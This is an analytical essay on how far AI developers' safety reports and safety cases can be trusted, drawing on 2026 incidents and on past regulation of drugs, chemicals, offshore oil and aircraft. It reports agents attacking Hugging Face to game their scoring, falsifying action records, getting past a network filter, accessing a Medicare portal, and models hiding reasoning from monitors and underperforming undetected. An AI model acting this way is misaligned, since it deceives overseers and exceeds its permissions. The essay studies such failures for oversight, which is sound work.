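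In Anthropic's favour, it made the change openly, when it could have avoided the criticism by keeping the pledge's wording and quietly interpreting it so loosely that it no longer had any effect. Its August risk report has a section listing changes to the policy. Stelling and colleagues want this kind of record because without one outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic has also let METR review parts of its risk reports. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review, published in May, of what Anthropic had written about automated research.

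### Who noticed the July attack?

Even an honest developer can report only what it knows. OpenAI did not notice when its agents' attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence the next day that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If OpenAI had written an honest risk report on 15 July, the report would not have mentioned the attack.

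OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and said it had since improved its monitoring. The account did not include the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Forlini also found it less technical than the one Hugging Face had released a month earlier.

On the same day, METR published a separate study by two of its own staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents, which were supposed to be solving problems in a security test, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Many people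 had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but the agents already had a way to produce them.

METR also found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of what they did. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small experiments. Larger falsifications would undermine any risk report based on such records, even an honest developer's.

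The investigation depended on OpenAI for its evidence. The company first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out how incomplete they were, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much broader set. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies but says it cannot rule them out.

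OpenAI also chose which dates and questions METR could examine. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it, so its study does not verify OpenAI's account of what the company knew and when. The terms of METR's work have varied between engagements. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's text (METR, 2026).

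| METR's work in 2026 | Access | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and its written reasoning | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 agent records | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for 10 business days | Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off |
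| Study of Anthropic's pace, November | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation. It depends more heavily on the companies for access, and either one can decline to invite it again.

### Pauses and a shelved model

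The best reason to trust developers is that several of them acted on unwelcome findings in 2026, to their own disadvantage. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had already disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

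In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for going beyond its instructions. No law required OpenAI to shelve the model, and a company has little obvious reason to invent such a fault in its own product. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can change what it does. OpenAI's loss was limited, though, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news came out.

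Outsiders could not tell exactly why OpenAI had paused training of its top models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would also decide when to end the pause.

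OpenAI was slower to report another incident. In August it learned that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the government on 10 September, at least ten days later, though it had taken only a night to announce Astra's test results. A company may need some time to work out what an agent did, but the people responsible for the portal could have used those days to look for damage.

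California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, which would be more serious if true. OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving some out, for example that they were minor and harmed nobody. But companies' totals cannot be compared without a common definition of an incident, and a low total may only mean that the company looked less hard.

### Which claims deserve belief

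People usually give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker, and it makes sense to read system cards the same way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also admits that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. A model that hides misbehaviour better may also draw fewer flags, so the admission makes the lower count less impressive. OpenAI says the findings about concealment and underperformance come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Readers can compare the good and bad results only because OpenAI published both.

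Some alarming claims also benefit the company. A "Critical" rating for cyber capability is a warning, but it also signals to customers and investors that the model is very powerful. An admission that safeguards failed has no such benefit, so it is more credible.

Good news is harder to judge, because a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model passes any one test 30% of the time, a safe one passes 90% of the time, and the tests are independent. If the developer announces a single test in advance and the model passes it, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 8%. If the developer instead runs five tests and publishes only one that the model passed, the chance falls only to about 17%, because even a dangerous model will usually pass at least one of the five.

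Now suppose the developer publishes all five results, four passes and one failure. The chance of danger drops to about 2%. A complete record that includes a failure can be much more reassuring than a single success, provided the reader knows that it is complete. Readers of today's cards can seldom know this, because they have no list of every test the developer ran. Anthropic and Google at least mention some of the tests whose results they withhold, so readers know that some results are missing.

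Competition discourages developers from reporting risks openly, because a company that publishes a bad result may look worse than a rival that never ran the test. If every developer had to publish results from the same tests, none would be at a disadvantage for being the only one to admit a problem. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their research, and a detailed account of a model's weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders.

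Punishing a company for what it discloses may also lead other companies to disclose less. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in penalties and lost business, and one in five concealed incidents is eventually discovered. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if being caught hiding it would cost more than $50 million. Governments can encourage reporting by reducing the penalty for prompt reports, punishing concealment more heavily, or making discovery more likely. Complete immunity for reported incidents would go too far, because companies would then have less reason to prevent them.

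The same worry affected METR's investigation of the July attack. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been more critical without this concern.

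## What would count as evidence that a model is safe?

Even if a developer publishes every test it ran in full and an outside auditor confirms the figures, readers still have to decide whether the results mean that the model is safe. A model that passes 40 tests may have a dangerous ability that none of them covered. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe, so that a reviewer can dispute each step.

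Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally support an upper bound on the probability that a model causes a catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably unachievable, and that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. A much shorter one can show how the parts fit together.

### The parts of a safety case

If a developer offers a strong coding model to the public, criminals might use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

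The developer starts with a claim that evidence could prove wrong. For example, it might claim that, over the next six months, fewer than one in a million attempts to get the model's help with an attack on a hospital will succeed. The claim that the model "is safe" is too vague to test.

The developer then describes who can use the model, how they reach it, and what tools it has. Here, people use M only through the developer's website, and M cannot connect to other computers. If the developer later lets customers connect M to their own networks, it can no longer rely on its earlier claim.

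The developer explains why the evidence supports the safety claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones. The evidence can include test results, incident records and accounts of how the developer trained the model. Some steps in the argument will rest on assumptions, for example that the testers the developer hires to attack the model are about as skilled as real criminals.

Finally, the developer names the events that would reopen the case. For M, these include a new jailbreak, a change to the safeguards, a real attack in which M helped, and the end of the six months. Without these triggers, a developer could keep citing a case that describes a product it no longer sells.

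### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors divided the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds.

| Argument | What the developer claims | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the disaster | A more capable model, or better tools for the same one |
| Control | The model could cause it, but safeguards would stop it | Attackers or models that can get past the safeguards |
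| Trustworthiness | The model could cause it, but will behave as its developer intends | Good behaviour in tests that does not carry over to real use |
| Deference | AI advisers with a good record judge the model safe | Advisers that make the same mistakes as the model |

The argument that a model is unable to cause a given harm is the simplest to check, because ordinary capability tests can support it, but it also weakens most directly as models improve. Anthropic still makes this argument about Opus 5.5 and novel biological weapons, while OpenAI can no longer make it about Astra and cyberattacks.

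A developer can still make a control argument once a model is capable of causing harm, but growing capability weakens that argument too, because a stronger model is harder to contain and monitor. Trustworthiness would matter most if the safeguards failed. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that even a model that fully shares its developers' intentions could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people understand. If they are right, trustworthiness alone would not be enough to show that such a model is safe.

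Deference to AI advisers is meant for a time when people can no longer evaluate the strongest models themselves. It is circular unless people have some other way to check the advisers. METR accepted a mild version of this when it had GPT-5.6 Sol read records of the July attack.

### How a reviewer would attack the hospital case

M is good at finding software flaws, so its developer cannot argue inability. It makes a control argument with three smaller claims.

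| Smaller claim | Evidence | Reviewer's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks requests for help with an attack | None of 10,000 trial requests succeeded | Staff wrote 100 requests and ran each one 100 times |
| The developer catches persistent attackers within a day | It caught 19 of 20 hired attackers | The sample is small, and the hired attackers had only a week |
| Nobody can run M without the filter | A security firm found no way for outsiders to copy M | The firm did not examine what employees could do |

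The figure of 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks because, at 95% confidence, it is consistent with a system that misses more than one attacker in five. The developer could hire more attackers, but would also need to give them more time, because a criminal seeking a ransom from a hospital may be willing to work for months.

A reviewer should also ask whether the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. All three could be true and M could still help an attacker by answering a programming question too routine for the filter to block. The developer might reply that the attacker could get the same answer from any other model. That is a fair point about how much harm M adds, but it supports a different claim from the one in the case, so the developer would have to rewrite the case to make that claim.

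One discovery could also overturn the whole case. If somebody found a universal jailbreak for M, like the one the UK's AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5, and posted it online, the 10,000 earlier trials would be very weak evidence that M is safe.

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Even if M's developer had written 10,000 different requests, the result would not support its claim. If *p* is the true chance that a request succeeds and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* trials fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, that value is about 3/*n*.

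| Independent trials with no success | Highest success rate still possible | Successes that rate would allow in 10 million attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300,000 |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | about 10 |

To support its claim of a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials with no successful requests. If one request succeeds, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

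A computer running ten short trials a second would finish 3 million in about three and a half days. But if a human expert spent six hours on each attempt, that many would take about 9,000 working years.

Layering safeguards could reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the filter and a separate monitor each miss at most one dangerous request in 1,000. The developer could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the two safeguards fail independently, together they would let through at most one dangerous request in a million. But if every request that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, the combined limit is still one in 1,000.

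OpenAI relies on layers of this kind so that if one protection fails, others can limit the harm (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). But containment and detection both failed in the July attack, so a reviewer should want tests of the whole system as well as of each layer.

### Why tests of AI break the assumptions

M's developer ran 100 requests 100 times each, but this does not amount to 10,000 independent trials. If success depends mainly on a request's wording, the number is closer to 100, and the success rate could be as high as about 3% rather than 3 in 10,000.

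Users also adapt, so the average success rate in a test is a poor guide to what a determined group can do. Suppose one request in a billion gets past the filter. Three million requests chosen at random would have only about a 0.3% chance of including one, but an attacker keeps what nearly worked, changes it and tries again. Once he succeeds, he can share the result with people who will succeed on their first attempt. Reporting how much effort the testers spent would be more informative, for example that five experts failed after 200 hours each.

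The evidence also depends on how closely the tests match actual use. A developer may test a model on a small imitation network for an hour, and a customer may then give it real passwords and leave it running for a week. The longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. Safeguards also change after testing, as they did with GPT-5.5, so the results may be for a version that nobody uses.

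### When a model recognises the test

Treating test results as evidence of safety also means assuming that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness", and OpenAI has seen more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous version.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it completes 10,000 trials without a failure, only about 1,000 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Those 1,000 trials can only rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000 in real use, which would still allow about 30,000 failures in 10 million attempts. If the model recognised every test, the trials would provide no evidence of how it behaves outside them.

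Of the four arguments, this problem most affects the one from trustworthiness, which depends on how the model tends to behave. It also threatens the argument from inability, since a model that holds back in a capability test will seem weaker than it is. A control argument is less affected if it rests on a separate filter, because the filter works the same way whether or not the model detects signs of a test.

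OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These thresholds will be hard to enforce if developers look for recognition mainly in a model's written reasoning, because a low count could mean either that the model recognises few tests or that it rarely mentions recognising them.

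The same difficulty affects what OpenAI calls monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat. GPT-6 Astra left this out more often, largely in tests where OpenAI had told it to evade monitoring.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad actions when the model writes down what it is doing, and 60% when it does not. If the model leaves this information out 5% of the time, the monitor misses about 3% of bad actions. If that rises to 30% of the time, the monitor misses about 13%. Out of 1,000 bad actions, the developer would then see about 870 flags instead of 970, and might wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

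### What AI developers left out

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but little of the method. All three authors work at a University of York centre for research on safe AI.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until they retire the system. In the AI literature, developers mostly use a safety case to justify releasing a finished model in which their tests have found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because test planes did not crash.

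By that standard, the hospital case leaves out most of what matters. Before training M, the developer should have asked how a coding model might harm a hospital, how likely and serious each harm was, and how much risk it would accept. It might then have left some material out of M's training. A reviewer who sees only the finished model and its filter cannot tell whether the developer considered doing so.

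Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published framework goes directly from the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks to the evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning good safety cases into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues think this would defeat the purpose, because a safety case is supposed to suit a particular system and change with it.

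Clymer's paper recommended that reviewers read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected the idea. An AI developer knows far more about its system than its reviewer does, so a second team assigned to prove the developer wrong could be useful even if the Ministry didn't need one.

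The strongest argument in their paper is that the long use of safety cases in other industries gives little reason to expect the same results in AI if AI developers do not adopt those industries' methods. Supporters of AI safety cases, including Buhl and colleagues, appeal to that record. Adopting the methods would help, but a developer can document every decision it made in training and still not know what abilities the finished model will have.

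Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection to safety cases. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers reply that a proper case involves gathering evidence about risk. They accept that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a document meant to approve a decision somebody has already made.

### Does the person who signs understand the case?

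Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case no longer reliably shows that the people who wrote it understood the system. Companies decide under more time pressure, and an AI model can now write a coherent case that no human has really grasped.

One proposed remedy is a second, smaller case, in which the decision-maker argues that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why the company framed the decision that way. For each subject, an assessor tests whether the decision-maker can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, and challenge and revise the argument. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters.

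Another step is to look for simplifications that are strictly false and ask whether they are true enough for the decision. In the hospital case, the developer used hired attackers as stand-ins for criminals. This may be good enough for a decision about teenage vandals but not for one about a well-funded gang.

The researchers tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They considered the danger that the agent might secretly pursue its own aims. They started from an existing safety case by Google DeepMind and found that they could not simply reuse its assurance about human oversight. They also raised three timing problems: RobotCorp might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable during the period the case covered, and code it had written might already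 be in robots the company had sold.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method was workable and led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. This result is useful, but the evidence is limited because the researchers played the roles themselves and one of them had devised the framework. They also designed tests of decision-makers' understanding but have not yet tried them out to see whether they measure it. The trial therefore shows that the method can expose gaps in a case, but not whether it would help a busy executive make better decisions.

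They also found that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which the companies could include in their own safety cases. Frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models.

### When can tests shift the burden of proof?

A regulator that wants developers to prove safety has to design a test that safe developers will take and unsafe ones will avoid. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about when this is possible. The theorem assumes the developer knows how its model behaves and that the regulator sees only a sample of the results.

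Suppose a model must give harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The developer pays a $99 million fee to apply for a licence worth $100 million, and the regulator asks the model one test question. If the answer is harmless, the developer gets the licence. Otherwise it gets nothing. A developer whose model fails 0.5% of the time expects to receive $99.5 million, which is more than the fee, so it applies. If the model fails 2% of the time, the developer expects only $98 million, so it doesn't apply, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is unsafe.

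The theorem is that a scheme of this kind exists if and only if the models that break the rule form a closed, convex set. "Closed" means, roughly, that a model exactly on the limit counts as breaking the rule. "Convex" means any random mixture of two rule-breaking models also breaks the rule.

Convexity matters because a mixture's expected payment is the average of its parts' expected payments. If neither part's expected payment covers the fee, the mixture's doesn't either. So if the mixture complies with the rule but its parts do not, the regulator has to either turn away a compliant service or let in a noncompliant one.

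Rules with several tests often let a developer comply by combining models that each fail. Suppose a rule requires an AI system to refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 85% in hacking. Model A refuses all the biology requests but only 80% of the hacking requests, and model B does the reverse, so neither complies on its own. A developer that sends each request to A or B at random, with equal probability, refuses 90% in both subjects and complies without having improved either model.

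The regulator can close this gap by drawing its question from either subject with equal chance and requiring an average refusal rate above 92.5%. No developer can then profit from a model that breaks the original rule, but the stricter rule also shuts out an honest developer whose single model refuses 90% of requests in each subject. Singh and colleagues point out that a regulator may be able to enforce each item on a checklist perfectly but not the checklist as a whole.

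The result is useful for rules on fairness or accuracy, the paper's main focus, but less so for catastrophic risk. If the limit is one failure in a million and the licence is worth $1 billion, a scheme with one question leaves a perfectly safe developer an expected profit of only $1,000. Requiring 10,000 harmless answers in a row raises this to about $10 million. The developer must also know its model's failure rate, which often nobody knows. And if the model behaves better in tests than in use, the regulator will be rewarding test behaviour that doesn't carry over to use.

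### A safety case before training continues

The July attack and the September escape both happened before any release. OpenAI responded on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to write than in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability adds complexity.

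*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, describes guidelines under which developers should check training tasks for ways to cheat, attack their own test environments to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run that is going wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve a run, and staff would write down their reasons for dissent in advance.

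This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or after release. Feakins and colleagues had already objected to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

thezvi regards the list as far better than current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wants OpenAI's board to have a veto too. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the model's trustworthiness, however well the controls worked.

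By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. During training, it therefore depends heavily on isolation and monitoring, believes models should have no live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of that isolation. In Clymer's terms, this is mainly a control argument, and trustworthiness matters more as the model gains wider access.

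thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims about models working covertly against their developers. The claims are that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The record of internal use is especially valuable because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a record with no attempts is weak evidence unless the monitors would have detected one.

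OpenAI's latest proposal would require developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. InfoCom reports that the evidence at the first threshold would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

OpenAI would base them on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of *p*₁, then *p*₂, and so on for *N* words, its perplexity is

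exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Safety assessments would therefore have to rely heavily on the other tests, or a model could become far more dangerous without reaching a threshold.

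### What present methods can show

Current methods work best for harms that are fairly common, easy to recognise and reversible. A developer can estimate how often a model invents a source or breaks a customer's code, then check the estimate against real use after a limited release. A few thousand varied trials are enough to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks.

For grave misuse, the evidence of safety is good when a model is clearly too weak to help. If it cannot complete the easier steps of building a weapon, even with expert help and good tools, a reviewer can reasonably accept the argument that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The evidence is much weaker when a model is close to being able to give dangerous help, as the inconclusive 2025 biology trial showed.

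Once a model is capable enough to help someone cause harm, developers can show how long skilled attackers tried and failed to get past its safeguards. Such evidence can justify a release limited to a few months and to customers the developer knows, provided the developer must reopen the case after any new jailbreak. It cannot support M's claim of one success in a million, because nobody can sample the methods that future attackers will invent. A control argument is weaker still for models whose weights are public, since users can remove the safeguards.

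Containment during training is easier to test, because the developer controls the setting and can cut the internet connection. But the results apply only to models about as capable as those used to test the containment.

The evidence is weakest on whether a highly capable model would work against its developers if it had a real chance of succeeding. If a test catches a model doing this, that is a good reason to stop. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it, because an untrustworthy model that recognised the test would pass just as a trustworthy one would. Research on models' internal workings may eventually make it possible to tell the two apart, and OpenAI has brought in the company Goodfire to do some of it. Until then, a developer's safety case on this risk has to rest mainly on control, and no developer could meet a regulator's demand for proof that its model is trustworthy.

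## What happened when other industries had to show safety first?

A legislature can demand evidence before anyone knows how to produce it well. In 1938, when the US Congress first made drug companies show that their products were safe, researchers were still working out how to run a controlled trial. An official at the FDA, the US drug regulator, credits the agency's later demands with making such trials the standard (quoted in Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Makers of chemicals, oil platforms and aircraft have also had to produce evidence of safety, with mixed results.

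### Drugs

Under a 1906 law, the US government had to prove that a drug's label was false before it could take the drug off the market. From 1912 it could also act against false cures, but only if it proved that the seller meant to deceive. Meadows gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government showed the jury death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar, but the jury still found for the salesman.

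In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat, made with a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that argues for approval rules for AI like those for drugs. The medicine killed 107 people, many of them children. Massengill had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol (The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

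The 1938 Act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application succeeded automatically if the FDA did not act in time.

Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to keep it off the US market, but the law barely regulated drugs that companies were still testing. According to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide in an unregulated trial. The FDA traced 17 US cases of birth defects to the drug (*Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*). The attack on Hugging Face also happened during testing.

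In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over drug trials and ended automatic approval. It also made companies prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked. According to the FDA, thousands of drug products have since left the market or changed their labels, many because they lacked supporting evidence.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the 1962 amendments cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. In the equation, companies introduce about 0.67 × (*N\** − *N*) new formulas a year, where *N* is the number already on the market and *N\** is the number they want there, which depends mainly on how many prescriptions they expect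 to sell. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments. He weighed the benefits patients lost against the money they no longer wasted on useless drugs, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's article leaves out any gain in safety, so the figure does not measure the overall effect of drug approval. His equation also rests on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. The equation attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery. If companies were running out of easy discoveries instead, the recovery might never have come.

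A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His equation implies a loss of about 66% for the later period. He argued that the British comparison understates the loss, because British companies also wanted to sell in the United States and would have dropped some drugs for the same reason. The law probably reduced innovation, but by an uncertain amount.

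Requiring proof before approval harmed some patients by delaying new drugs. According to a critical 1979 essay in the Cato Institute's archive, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none. Congress later dealt with much of the delay without lowering the standard of proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA increase its reviewing staff by 60%, and the agency aimed to finish reviews within ten months by 2002. *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper on the present costs of FDA rules, finds that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had enormous net benefits. The vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. With more money, regulators can therefore review products faster and still demand strong evidence.

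### Chemicals

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market without a safety review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. To order tests, the agency usually needed some evidence that a chemical might be harmful, which was hard to get without tests.

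Over the next 40 years, the EPA restricted five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals and ordered tests on about 200. In 1989, after a decade of preparation, it banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Companies had to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and most of their notices contained no health data.

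The European Union reversed this arrangement in 2007 under a rule called "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply information about its hazards, and larger volumes require more tests. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had registered about 21,500 substances.

A registered chemical is not necessarily safe, and its file may be incomplete. German authorities reported in 2018 that about a third of the files they examined for high-volume chemicals did not meet the data requirements. EU authorities must still show an unacceptable risk before they restrict most chemicals, and their list of restrictions has only about 70 entries, some inherited from older laws. Companies spent billions of euros on registration, and many of the tests used animals. The EU rule clearly produced far more information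 than the American one, but the counts of files and restrictions don't measure how much it improved people's health.

Congress reformed the US law in 2016. The EPA no longer had to find the least burdensome remedy, could order tests more easily, and had to decide whether each new chemical was safe before companies could manufacture it. In 2024 the agency issued final rules on five existing chemicals. One covered the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, and came 35 years after the agency's first attempt at such a rule. Companies can still sell existing chemicals while the agency reviews them, so a slow review favours the seller.

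### Offshore oil

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas towards the fire, and 167 people died.

A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to reveal how badly the operator managed safety. He made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. It moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Under regulations from 1992, each operator had to write a safety case for its installation, covering the main hazards, how managers controlled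 them, and how people would shelter and escape. An operator could not run a platform until the Executive had accepted the case.

Britain has not had a platform disaster on that scale since, but this is weaker evidence for the safety case than it seems. The British industry had one such disaster in roughly its first 25 years. If that was the true rate and the regulations changed nothing, the chance of none in the following 34 years would be e^(−34/25), or about 26%.

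Accidents that happen more often, such as oil and gas leaks, would be a better guide. But the official database of leaks began only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so it has no figures from before the disaster. Leaks became rarer in the decades that followed, but the industry also shrank and its equipment changed. By the industry's account, operators had already spent about £1 billion on safety before the new regulations began, and a separate rule from 1989 had required them to install emergency valves on pipelines. Some of the improvement therefore came from the shock of the disaster and from ordinary detailed rules.

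### Aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer proposes tests to show that the design meets each requirement, runs them, and submits the results. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

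Boeing had to show the FAA that its 737 MAX was safe before releasing it in 2017. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the aircraft did not know. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Bad sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

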